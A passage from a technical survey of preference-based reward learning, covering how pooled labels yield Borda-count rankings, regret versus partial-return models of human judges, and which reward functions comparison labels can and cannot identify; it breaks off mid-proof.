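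Noise in the judges' choices would reveal some of the missing information. If each judge chose according to the logistic curve, those who slightly prefer A would often pick B, while those who strongly prefer B would almost never pick A. A would then win only 44 per cent of comparisons, and the fit would put B ahead by 0.24, which is the right order but much too small a gap.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences the judge but is missing from the reward model's input. Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If the chatbot is trained with a reward model fitted to the users' votes, it mentions the grant less,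 which helps most users slightly and hurts the poorer ones a great deal.

They prove that the pooled fit ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. An option's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs and a separate score for every option. As with circular preferences, the best fit matches each option's observed winning rate. Raising an option's score always raises its predicted rate, so a higher winning rate means a higher score. (Their version adds a small penalty on large scores, which leaves the order unchanged.)

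A Borda count depends on which other options are in the data. If the example also includes an answer C, a slightly worse paraphrase of B, the 60 per cent rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40 per cent rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

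B now leads A by 0.31 in the fitted scores, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models are especially exposed to this because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and how many end up in the data depends largely on chance in sampling.

The rule also rewards dishonesty. If the 60 per cent falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40 per cent and A would rank first again.

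Some defend Borda counts because they favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them. Halpern and colleagues describe this as choosing the compromise, though critics call the result bland. Average preference is also disputed. It assumes that 5 points mean the same to one person as to another, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving extra weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The two rules produce the same order when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, independently of the others. In general, though, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average preferences from comparisons alone.

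How much a population can lose this way depends on how consistently people choose. Halpern and colleagues report a bound for judges whose preferences lie on a scale from 0 to 1 and who follow the Bradley–Terry model with scores multiplied by η. When η is large, judges are nearly always consistent, and the best average preference can be at least about η times the Borda winner's. No method that uses only one comparison per judge can guarantee a ratio better than about η/2.

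A neural network can violate even the guarantees of the Borda count. Its scores all depend on the same weights, so training cannot adjust each score independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward built as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank a pair the wrong way round even when every judge agrees on it, because fitting the other comparisons reduces the total loss more.

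### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest way to handle disagreement is to take a majority vote on each pair before training. This replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat. In the example with three answers, A wins again. But a 51 per cent majority then counts as much as a unanimous vote, so the labels contain even less information about the strength of preferences.

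Halpern and colleagues address paraphrases with a loss that gives less weight to answers with many near neighbours. This provably limits the effect of adding one more near-copy. Someone has to define how close two answers are, and the rewards depend on that definition.

Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model output a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version the distribution is normal, with a mean m and a standard deviation σ that both depend on the answer, and

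probability that a beats b = Φ((m_a − m_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

When the distribution is wide, judges probably disagree about the answer. The researchers tested this on chatbot data in which some judges had compared answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the model which criterion each judge had used. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25 per cent of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Their second version, which gives a probability to each of a fixed set of scores, did so on 32 per cent when they ranked answers by the average score. Ranking by a very low percentile of the distribution cut this to 13 per cent, with accuracy on helpfulness at 66 per cent, compared with 68 for the ordinary model. The improvement therefore came from ranking cautiously, which would also penalise harmless answers that divide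 people. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also predicts a distribution over ratings, which can have two peaks if some judges love an answer and others hate it.

A policy can also be chosen without a common score. The two-player game used for circular preferences attains the η/2 bound, so its worst-case loss is at most about half that of the Borda winner. However, the result may be a lottery over several answers, and the method leaves no reward function for other uses.

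Developers can address the cause by collecting more data from each judge. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons per person, instead of one, can be enough to identify the types of judge and how common each is, if preferences have a fairly simple structure. A judge's response time may also indicate how strong the preference is. A developer who knows the types could maximise average preference or choose a rule that protects minorities. Identifying the types requires records of who gave which label, which pooled data sets often lack.

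Learning separate reward functions for groups or individuals, as in LEMUR, represents disagreement most fully. Each model then has fewer labels to learn from, unless the models share most of their weights. A system that serves everyone at once still needs a rule for combining the reward functions, and one that adapts to each user may reinforce what that person already believes.

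## What the judge is assumed to score

Careless answers, ties and disagreements all concern how labels vary around a score. A preference model must also include an assumption about what the score measures, and collecting more labels does not correct that assumption if it is wrong.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the choice with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car escapes an almost certain crash with only a scrape. Suppose a crash gives a reward of −100, a scrape −5 and everything else 0. The partial return is then 0 for the first clip and −5 for the second, so the partial return model predicts that judges prefer the first clip 99 per cent of the time.

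The crash happens after the clip ends, so the partial return doesn't include it. A judge who scored clips this way would have to ignore the crash even though the last frame makes it obvious that it is coming. The problem is even clearer in chess. If the only reward comes from winning, every clip from the middle of a game has a partial return of zero, and the judge would have to be indifferent between a winning position and a hopeless one.

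### Adding the start and the end

The simplest remedy is to add the value of the state in which the clip ends. For a segment of n moves, this gives the expected return:

expected return = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁ + V\*(sₙ)

The doomed car now scores −100 and the other −5. But this statistic favours clips that start in a good place. A vehicle that idles next to its destination scores higher than one that drives perfectly from the far side of the grid. Subtracting the value of the starting state removes this advantage:

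change in expected return = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁ + V\*(sₙ) − V\*(s₀)

The doomed car started out safe, so its score is still −100. The car that escapes scores −5 + 0 − (−5) = 0, because a scrape was the best outcome still available. If both clips start in the same state, that state's value cancels and the two statistics give the same prediction.

Regret compares each decision with the best one available:

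regret = [V\*(s₀) − Q\*(s₀, a₀)] + … + [V\*(sₙ₋₁) − Q\*(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)]

In a deterministic world, where the state and action fix the next state, regret is just the change in expected return with the sign reversed. Without discounting, Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) is then rₜ + V\*(sₜ₊₁), so the regret of a three-move segment is

V\*(s₀) − r₀ − V\*(s₁) + V\*(s₁) − r₁ − V\*(s₂) + V\*(s₂) − r₂ − V\*(s₃)

The values of the two intermediate states each appear once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so they cancel. What remains is

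regret = V\*(s₀) − (r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + V\*(s₃))

A judge can therefore work out regret without assessing every move, by considering how good the situation was at the start, how good it is at the end, and what reward came in between. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used this version when they taught people to judge by regret because it is easier to explain.

The formula also implies that regret and partial return make the same predictions when both segments start in the same state and end the task. Their final values are then zero, and V\*(s₀) cancels when we compare them, so only the partial returns are left. For example, a direct trip from three cells away has a return of 48 and a regret of 0. A trip from the same cell with one wrong turn has a return of 46 and a regret of 2. The difference is 2 under both models. This requires complete trips, though, and the clips that judges see usually stop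 partway through.

### Good decisions and good luck

When outcomes depend partly on chance, a bad decision can turn out well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a grid with tunnels, where a vehicle that enters one tunnel comes out of another at random, and one exit has a sheep on it.

In a simpler version, a vehicle is ten moves from its destination and next to a tunnel with two equally likely exits. One is a single move from the destination, and getting there gives the usual −1. The other is on top of the sheep, which gives −50 and ends the trip. Driving by road is worth 41, while entering the tunnel is worth

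Q\* = 0.5 × (−1 + 50) + 0.5 × (−50) = −0.5

Entering the tunnel therefore has a regret of 41.5, wherever the vehicle comes out. The change in expected return is −1 + 50 − 41 = 8 if the vehicle is lucky and −50 − 41 = −91 if it hits the sheep. A single move along the road scores 0 on both. A judge comparing the road with the lucky trip through the tunnel almost always picks the tunnel if they go by the change in expected return, and the road if they go by regret.

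The gap between the two statistics is the luck in each move, meaning how much better things turned out than the action deserved on average:

luck = rₜ + V\*(sₜ₊₁) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)

Luck is 49 − (−0.5) = 49.5 for the lucky trip and −49.5 for the unlucky one. The change in expected return equals luck minus regret, which for the lucky trip is 49.5 − 41.5 = 8. If regret included luck, a perfect decision with an unlucky outcome could score worse than a reckless one that turned out well. Because regret excludes luck, optimal segments always have zero regret and all others have more, which affects what labels can reveal about the reward function.

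Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and has a one in ten million chance of winning $1 million, so buying it loses $1.90 on average. If we count dollars as rewards, a clip of someone buying the winning ticket has a partial return of 999,998. Its regret is still 1.90, and the regret model predicts that 87 per cent of judges would prefer a clip of someone who keeps the $2.

Whether people judge this way is an empirical question. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they judge. For example, "Who made the better choice?" and "Who ended up better off?" could get opposite answers about the same two clips.

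### What the judge expects to happen next

Both regret and the change in expected return use V\*, so using either one assumes that judges can recognise the best possible behaviour. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is less plausible where judges lack expertise. They designed their delivery task so that bad driving is easy to spot but the best route is usually hard to find.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, drop this assumption. Their bootstrapped return is

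bootstrapped return = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁ + V(sₙ)

where V, without the star, is whatever the judge expects to follow from the last state, rightly or wrongly. The expected return above is the special case in which the judge's expectations are correct and optimal behaviour follows. The partial return is the case in which V is zero everywhere.

In their example, a robot should reach a treasure quickly. Clip A shows one step to the left edge of the grid, and clip B shows two steps towards the treasure. Each step has a reward of −1, so the partial returns are −1 and −2. A judge who wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure, will prefer A. An algorithm that uses the true map and the regret model can fit this choice only by assigning a large reward on the left. The bootstrapped model can instead represent the judge's mistake in V and leave the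 reward at the treasure.

The algorithm learns r and V together by minimising the usual cross-entropy loss, then trains the agent on r alone. Marklund and Van Roy prove that r captures the judge's goals under two conditions. A reward function must be able to express the judge's preferences over complete futures, and the judge must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The second condition also requires the judge to believe that what happens in a clip has no permanent effect on how often the agent visits each state.

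They tested the method on a grid of 25 cells with two simulated judges who shared a goal. One knew that the walls were solid, and the other believed that the robot could pass through them. The algorithm recovered the same reward function from both sets of choices, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and larger values of V made learning slower. Using pairs of clips that end in the same state reduces the number of comparisons needed, because V then cancels. Since the simulated judges followed the model exactly, the experiment shows that goals can be separated from beliefs in principle, but not that people judge clips this way.

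Marklund and Van Roy cite the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, in which the learned rewards rose before a point was scored, as evidence that people do look ahead. The evidence is weak, since judges who looked only at points scored could produce the same effect.

*SP3O* (by Assmus, Zhang and Ying) assumes that judges score a clip by adding up the rewards before the last move, then adding an estimate of the return from the last move onwards if the policy in the clip continues. Judges have to guess how this driver would continue, but they don't have to know the best way to drive. The model allows their guess to be off by a limited amount.

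In both models, the expected future depends only on how the clip ends. If one vehicle drives in circles before reaching a cell and another goes straight to it, the bootstrapped return assigns both the same expected future, although a real judge might conclude that the first driver is lost.

### Moments that count for more

All the statistics so far add up rewards with equal weight, apart from any discounting, and the reward for a move does not depend on earlier moves. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, question both assumptions. People are highly sensitive to remarkable moments, and because they watch a clip from beginning to end, early events can affect how they judge later ones. Their score is a weighted sum,

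score = w₀r̂₀ + w₁r̂₁ + … + wₙ₋₁r̂ₙ₋₁

where each reward r̂ₜ can depend on everything in the clip up to that move, and each weight wₜ can depend on the whole clip. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, learns both from the labels. If every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on the current state and action, the score is the partial return. In the actual network, the weights add up to 1, so equal weights give the average reward instead of the sum.

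This model assumes much less about the judge. It does not require the judge to have a correct idea of optimal behaviour, and it can represent someone who remembers only the crash. However, the weights are used only to explain the labels, not to train the agent, which receives the unweighted r̂ₜ at each step. A moment that dominated the judge's verdict may therefore count for little more than any other in training.

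Kim and colleagues tested the model with labels from real people. In tasks with a simulated four-legged robot navigating mazes, agents trained on the model's rewards scored 49 on average, compared with 20 for a standard reward model and 59 for the task's own reward function. In tasks with a robot arm, the difference between the two models was small, 75 compared with 73. A different network that used the history of the clip but had no weights scored only 24 in the mazes, so memory alone does not explain the improvement. It may come from the weights or from the transformer itself.

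### One pair under every statistic

On a straight road, a coin lies four moves from the destination. As in the delivery task, the coin stays where it is after the vehicle collects it, so a move onto its cell always gives −1 + 1 = 0. There are two clips:

- **Detour:** a vehicle three moves from the destination backs up to the coin and returns. Its rewards are 0 and −1.
- **Approach:** a vehicle eight moves from the destination drives two moves towards it. Its rewards are −1 and −1.

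The optimal values are 48 at three moves away, 46 at six and 44 at eight, counting the coin the vehicle collects on the way.

| Statistic | Detour | Approach | Probability of preferring the approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | 27% |
| Weighted sum, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | −0.2 | −1 | 31% |
| Bootstrapped return, with correct expectations | −1 + 48 = 47 | −2 + 46 = 44 | 5% |
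| Change in expected return | 47 − 48 = −1 | 44 − 44 = 0 | 73% |
| Regret (lower is better) | 1 | 0 | 73% |

The partial return favours the detour because of the coin. The bootstrapped return favours it even more strongly because the detour ends close to the destination, even though it also started close to it. Only the last two statistics account for the starting point, and they agree because nothing on this road is random.

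With these rewards, no weights that add up to 1 would make the weighted sum favour the approach. A learned reward could do so by penalising vehicles that double back.

Knox and colleagues also consider a more flexible score, a weighted sum of the starting value, the partial return and the final value. Weights of (0, 1, 1) give the expected return, (−1, 1, 1) give the change in expected return, and (0, 1, 0) give the partial return alone. Fitting the weights to people's choices is one way to find out how much each part matters to them.

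### The optimal values inside the loss

With the partial return model, computing the loss on a label takes little more than adding up the rewards in two short clips. The regret model also needs V\* and Q\*, the optimal values under the candidate reward function, which changes throughout training. On the nine-cell road, for example, moving the destination changed the regret of the westward drive from 0 to 4.

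An exact calculation would therefore have to find the best policy again after every change to the reward function. Knox and colleagues trained their version with 5,000 passes through the data, so an exact calculation would mean solving the whole task thousands of times to learn one reward function. Early inverse reinforcement learning had the same problem, and Knox and colleagues see that field's progress since then as a reason for optimism.

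#### Reusing a fixed set of policies

Their own solution uses successor features and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether a move collects a coin or reaches the destination. For a fixed policy, the successor features of a state are the expected totals of each feature from that state onwards. They depend on the policy and the map but not on the weights, so the algorithm needs to compute them only once. Multiplying them by any set of weights gives the value of the policy under the reward function with those weights.

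Consider the policy "drive to the destination" from three cells away. Its successor features are two ordinary moves and one arrival, so its value is

2 × (reward per move) + 1 × (reward for arrival)

With rewards of −1 and 50, this value is 48. If training lowers the reward for arrival to 30, we can recompute the value as 28 without simulating another trip.

A second policy bumps against the edge of the grid forever. With a discount factor of 0.999, which Knox and colleagues used to keep such totals finite, its successor features are 1,000 ordinary moves and no arrivals. At −1 per move, its value is −1,000, and the first policy is clearly better. If a candidate reward function gave +1 per move, the second policy's value would be 1,000 and the first's only about 52. Taking the higher of the two values selects the better policy for each reward function.

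The full algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw random reward functions, find the best policy for each, and store its successor features if they are new. Stop after 300 duplicates in a row. In the delivery task this left 70 reward functions.
2. For the current weights, estimate V\* and Q\* by the highest value that any stored policy achieves. In practice, the algorithm uses a smooth approximation of the maximum so that it can compute gradients.
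3. Use these estimates to calculate the regret of each segment and the cross-entropy loss, adjust the weights to lower the loss, and return to step 2.

To make the test harder, the researchers removed every stored policy that was optimal for the true reward function.

No policy can do better than the optimal one, so the highest stored value is at most V\*. If none of the stored policies is good under the current weights, the estimated regret can be badly wrong. Knox and colleagues found that the loss repeatedly fell and then jumped up again, so they kept the weights with the lowest loss from the whole run. The method was also slower than learning with partial returns. It suits a small grid with six features, but a robot that works from camera images has no such list of features. Knox and colleagues suggest that features taken from inside a trained neural network might work instead, but they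 did not test this.

#### Learning the policy directly

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by not learning a reward function. It uses maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the return includes a bonus for acting unpredictably as well as the usual rewards. The bonus for taking action a in state s is −α log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses a in s, and α sets the size of the bonus.

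With this bonus, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q\*(s, a)/α). The value V\*(s) equals α times the logarithm of the sum of these exponentials, so dividing by the sum gives

π\*(a|s) = exp((Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s))/α) = exp(A\*(s, a)/α)

and taking logarithms gives

A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a|s)

The advantage of an action is therefore just the logarithm of how often the best policy would choose it, multiplied by α. The regret model needs only the sum of these advantages, so one can replace A\* with the log-probabilities of the policy in training. Without discounting, the loss on a label becomes

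−log logistic(α × [sum of log π(a|s) over the preferred segment − sum of log π(a|s) over the other])

Suppose that α is 1 and the policy drives towards the destination with probability 0.7 and picks each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. The log-probabilities are −0.36 and −2.30. For a two-move approach and a two-move retreat, the difference is 2 × (−0.36 + 2.30) = 3.89. The model predicts that judges prefer the approach 98 per cent of the time, and a label that agrees adds 0.02 to the loss. An untrained policy that picks all four directions equally often would have a loss of 0.693. Lowering the loss is ordinary supervised learning and doesn't require estimating values or a separate stage of trial and error.

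Probabilities must add up to 1, so training cannot raise the advantage of every action at once. Hejna and colleagues prove that the learned log-probabilities are always the optimal advantages for some reward function. They also prove that, with unlimited labels from judges who follow the regret model, the method finds the best policy for the judges' reward function.

With limited data, though, the loss doesn't depend on actions that appear in none of the clips, so many policies can have the same loss, including some that often choose those actions. The researchers therefore multiply the sum for the losing segment by a number between 0 and 1. Raising the probabilities of the actions in both segments by the same factor then lowers the loss, so training keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the data.

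They tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks. When the policy received object positions directly and each clip appeared in only one comparison, the method beat others that learn from the same data on five of the six tasks. With camera images and the same kind of labels, it did about as well on most tasks as a method that learned a reward function first, while training in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and using about a fifth as many parameters. A program supplied the labels by estimating regret, so these results show that the algorithm works when its preference model is right.

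Tests with 100 or 500 human labels gave mixed results. On one dataset from a one-legged robot, the method scored 109 and Preference Transformer scored 87. On one dataset from a two-legged robot, the method scored 48 and Preference Transformer scored 77. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the labels for the two-legged robot did not follow the regret model, because a single person produced them using rules planned in advance.

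Without a reward function, the method also has nothing to carry over to a new map. A reward for reaching the destination still makes sense when the roads change, but a policy of turning west at a certain corner may not. The method also assumes that the judge's discount factor is known. Knox and colleagues point out that psychologists and economists have firmly established that people do not typically discount the future by a constant factor per step.

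Direct preference optimisation is a special case in which each segment is one step long and both start from the same state. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses regret to score a language model's answers, on the grounds that people compare an answer with the better one they can imagine.

*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) objects that contrastive preference learning treats all behaviour in the data as if the optimal policy had produced it. If one clip is worse because a less skilled policy produced it, the algorithm can wrongly attribute the difference to chance in the environment. The paper proposes taking into account which policy produced each clip and defining regret relative to that policy. Training then raises the probability of the preferred actions and also corrects for the long-term differences between that policy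 and the optimal one.

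## Reward functions that the labels cannot tell apart

Two different reward functions can give every possible label the same probability. Their cross-entropy loss is then always equal, and more labels of the same kind won't help an algorithm choose between them. This is sometimes harmless. A judge who never makes mistakes gives the same labels whether an arrival is worth 50 points and a move −1, or 100 and −2, and the best route is the same either way. In other cases, the two functions would lead the vehicle in opposite directions.

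### Recovering the behaviour or the reward

In Knox and colleagues' definition of an identifiable preference model, a judge follows the model exactly and labels every possible pair of segments of some fixed length, each pair infinitely often. An algorithm then looks for the reward function and discount factor with the lowest loss under the same model. The model is identifiable if, for every task and segment length, every solution has exactly the same set of optimal policies as the judge's own reward function and discount factor. One counterexample is therefore enough to show that a model is not identifiable.

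*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which changes to a reward function leave the data the same, and then whether those changes matter for the reward function's intended use.

One such change is potential shaping, which gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. On the grid, without discounting, if a cell's potential is minus its distance from the destination, a move towards the destination gains 1 point and a move away loses 1. These changes add up to 3 over any complete trip from three cells away, because the potentials of the cells in between cancel, so the best trip is still the best. The change does show up in short clips, where the total reward of the two-move approach goes from −2 to 0 and that of the retreat from −2 to −4.

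Skalse and colleagues assume that judges go by discounted partial return and that the algorithm knows the discount factor. With unlimited labels, they prove the following:

| The judge compares | Left open by labels with logistic noise | Left open by labels without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Segments of any length | Only the rewards of impossible moves | At least the scale as well, and in some tasks any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |
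| Complete runs from a starting state | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and the rewards of moves the agent can never reach | At least the same, and the scale |

Noisy labels of either kind are enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment, but noiseless labels sometimes aren't. Noise helps because, under the logistic curve, the size of the difference in reward determines how often the better option is preferred.

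The first result can be proved by comparing a single move with an empty segment, which contains no moves and so has a return of 0. At a temperature of 1, the judge prefers a move with reward r with probability logistic(r), so the log-odds of that preference equal r. If judges choose the move 73.1 per cent of the time, its reward is 1. It is hard to imagine asking a person to compare a move with nothing, and Knox and colleagues' definition excludes the question because it requires both segments to have the same length. This difference in the comparisons allowed is why the partial return model can recover the whole reward function in one paper and fail to identify even the best behaviour in the other.

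Noiseless labels can still determine the relative sizes of rewards if the right segments exist. In an example by Skalse and colleagues, one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives 1 + γ. Taking the second action once ties with taking the first twice, and that tie fixes the ratio between the rewards. Marklund and Van Roy prove that an exact ranking of segments by bootstrapped return determines the reward function up to its scale and an added constant.

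### Adding a constant to every reward

Let r′ = r + c for every move. A segment of n moves gains nc in partial return, so for two segments of equal length the difference becomes

(R₁ + nc) − (R₂ + nc) = R₁ − R₂

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises the returns of two n-step segments by the same amount, nc, so the difference between their returns doesn't change. The partial return model uses only this difference, so the preference probabilities and the loss stay the same. With discounting, both segments gain c(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹), which also cancels. This holds for both noisy and noiseless labels.

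If every episode lasts N moves, the constant c adds Nc to the return of every policy and doesn't change which is best. The same is true of a discounted task that never ends, where every policy gains c/(1 − γ). *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains this as shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ − 1), which adds c to the reward for every move. But shaping requires a potential of zero in states that end the task, so the equivalence doesn't hold on the last move of an episode.

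A delivery trip ends when the vehicle arrives. If we add 2 to every reward, an ordinary move gives +1 instead of −1, and arriving gives 52 instead of 50. The direct trip from three cells away is now worth 54, but a vehicle that first drives in circles for 100 moves gets 154. Without discounting, the vehicle should now never arrive, even though the labels on segments of equal length are unchanged. Any constant above 1 has this effect.

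Heavy discounting can hide the problem. At γ = 0.9, driving forever is worth only 10, so the vehicle still prefers to arrive. This preference reverses only when the discount factor is above 51/52, or about 0.98. Christiano and colleagues trained their agents with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.995.

Something other than the labels has to set the constant. Christiano and colleagues chose it so that rewards average zero, which can lead to the wrong behaviour when episodes vary in length. Suppose an untrained vehicle never reaches the destination and hits a sheep on one move in 20. Its average reward per move is (19 × −1 − 50)/20 = −3.45. Subtracting this average raises the reward for an ordinary move to +2.45, so the vehicle again earns the most by driving forever. Other researchers restrict rewards to a fixed range or penalise large ones. Knox and colleagues object that none of these papers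 discusses what the choice assumes about the judges' goals.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for reward learning, includes two tasks that expose such hidden choices. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states or end the episode. Every reward is +1 in the first task and −1 in the second, so the agent should keep moving in the first and stop in the second. An algorithm that tends to learn negative rewards does well on the second task and badly on the first. Under the partial return model, all segments with the same number of moves tie in both tasks, so labels comparing those segments can't show which task the agent is in.

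### Fixed-length episodes and padding

One remedy is to make all episodes equally long. In their 2017 robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues replaced the usual endings, such as the robot falling over, with a penalty that the agent had to learn. In the Atari games, they hid the end of each game from the agent, making play one continuous episode. They did this because an ending gives away information about the task. The documentation of imitation, a software library for reward learning, makes the same point about two standard tests, in which a car must reach the top of a hill or a cart must keep a pole upright. The first ends when the car reaches the top and the second when the pole falls, so an algorithm can solve either by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative. The library's default settings block Christiano and colleagues' method on tasks whose episodes vary in length.

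Fixed episode lengths also make the unknown constant harmless, although Knox and colleagues know of no earlier paper that gives this as the reason for using them. However, fixing the length changes the task. If a delivery episode always lasts 100 steps, the designer has to decide what the vehicle does after it arrives, and the judges have to compare clips of a parked vehicle with clips of a moving one.

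Knox and colleagues use padding instead. A finished trip continues in an imaginary state that the vehicle never leaves, where every step has a reward of exactly 0. A three-step segment can then contain one real move and two padding steps. The constant applies only to real moves, so it no longer cancels:

| Rewards | Arrive on move 1, then two padding steps | Arrive on move 3 | Probability of preferring the first |
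|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per move, 50 on arrival | 50 | 48 | 88% |
| +1 per move, 52 on arrival | 52 | 54 | 12% |

The padding step serves the same purpose as the empty segment in the proof above, because its return is also known in advance. It works only if the data include pairs with different numbers of real moves. Knox and colleagues found that the partial return model did far worse without such pairs.

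They call the method imperfect. The designer chooses the zero rather than learning it from the labels, and this choice assumes that judges place no value on the time after a trip. A judge who thinks the vehicle can go on to its next delivery may value that time. Skalse and colleagues make the same assumption by giving terminal states a reward of zero.

### A gamble that the labels barely reveal

Padding fixes the zero point of the rewards but not their relative sizes, which matter when outcomes depend on chance. Knox and colleagues prove this with a task that has a single decision. A safe action gives a reward of 0. A risky action gives r or −10 with equal probability, and the task then ends. The risky action is worth (r − 10)/2 on average, so it is better than the safe action when r = 11 and worse when r = 9.

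| | r = 11 | r = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of the risky action | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Noiseless ranking by partial return | Win, safe, loss | Win, safe, loss |
| Noiseless ranking by regret | Win and loss tie, then safe | Safe, then win and loss tie |
| A noisy partial-return judge prefers safe to a win | Once in about 59,900 comparisons | Once in about 8,100 comparisons |

A noiseless judge who goes by partial return gives the same labels whether r is 11 or 9, so no algorithm can learn from them whether to gamble. Noisy labels do differ, but only in how often judges prefer the safe clip to the win, which is extremely rare either way. The probability is 1/(1 + e¹¹) when r = 11 and 1/(1 + e⁹) when r = 9. Even if 28,000 judges in a row preferred the win, the odds in favour of r = 11 over r = 9 would rise by a factor of only 20. If a tenth of the answers were random, as Christiano and colleagues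 assumed, evidence of that strength would typically take about 31 million comparisons.

Under the regret model, by contrast, 62 per cent of judges prefer the gamble at r = 11 and 38 per cent at r = 9, so about 25 comparisons provide the same evidence. Skalse and colleagues obtain a similar advantage by asking the judge to compare probability distributions over complete runs instead of single outcomes, since the choice between the gamble and the safe option differs in the two cases.

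Partial return causes trouble here because the stakes are large relative to the noise. If all rewards were a tenth as large, contrary answers would make up 25 or 29 per cent of the total, and fewer than a thousand comparisons would usually be enough. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines the same difficulty in language models. In the worst case, the number of labels needed grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The paper's algorithm reduces this to polynomial growth, partly by updating the source of the second response so that the comparisons stay close. In the gamble, a clip worth 10 would help in the same way, since judges would prefer the win to it 73 per cent of the time at r = 11 and 27 per cent at r = 9, but none of the three possible clips is worth 10.

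Relying on noise is risky even where it carries information. Knox and colleagues call it a crutch, because noise is supposed to represent human error and people's errors may not follow the logistic curve. If judges give the contrary answer once in 8,100 comparisons, r could be 9, or it could be 11 and the judges could have a temperature of 1.22 instead of 1.

Knox and colleagues also tested gambles on small grids, with 3,000 labelled pairs per grid. A safe destination gave a reward of 50, while risky destinations gave a high or a low reward with equal probability. A program generated the labels using the same preference model as the learner, with or without noise. The regret model led to near-optimal driving on every grid. The partial return model failed on all ten grids where the risky destinations gave 1,000 or −50, with or without noise. Where they gave 100 or −1,000, it failed on all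 ten grids without noise and succeeded on all ten with noise.

Noiseless partial-return labels can also fail to identify the best policy in a deterministic environment. Suppose a vehicle can leave a car park through an exit with reward −4 or by a detour of two moves. If each detour move has reward −1, the detour is better, with a total of −2. If each has reward −3, the exit is better, because the detour totals −6. Labels comparing single moves are the same in both cases, because one detour move has a higher reward than the exit. Comparing segments of two moves would distinguish the cases, but Knox and colleagues show how to build a similar counterexample for any fixed segment length by making the detour longer.

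### Single moves and the discount factor

Discounting starts with the second reward in a segment, so a single move has the same partial return at any γ. Under the partial return model, labels on single moves therefore give no information about γ. This limitation affects chatbots because their training usually treats a whole answer as one move.

In the earlier example with two destinations, the far one (worth 50, ten moves away) was better without discounting, and the near one (worth 20, two moves away) was better at γ = 0.9. Put the near destination to the west and the far one to the east, and compare a single move in each direction. Both moves give −1, so the partial return model predicts a tie at any γ. Regret does depend on γ:

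| Discount factor | Regret of moving west | Regret of moving east | Probability of preferring east |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 3.75 | 2% |

Longer segments contain some information about γ under partial return. Collecting a coin worth 1 now instead of one move later adds 1 − γ to the segment's return, so at γ = 0.9 judges would prefer the earlier coin 52.5 per cent of the time. Favouring this rate over an even split by 20 to 1 would typically take about 2,400 comparisons.

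Designers usually set the discount factor γ themselves. Christiano and colleagues used no discounting inside clips, which they said could mean that judges don't care when things happen within a clip. They did discount when training the agent. Skalse and colleagues also take γ as given. If people don't discount by a constant factor, there may be no right value for γ. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies rewards inferred from demonstrations and finds that, even with infinite data, a reward learned under one form of discounting can be too ambiguous to give the right policy under another.

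### Why regret labels determine the best behaviour

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable, with or without noise. The proof requires only that judges choose the segment with less regret more than half the time, and choose evenly if the regrets are equal. It has four steps:

1. The algorithm searches all reward functions and discount factors, including the judge's own. The lowest possible loss requires the right probability for every pair, so any solution must reproduce all the judge's probabilities.
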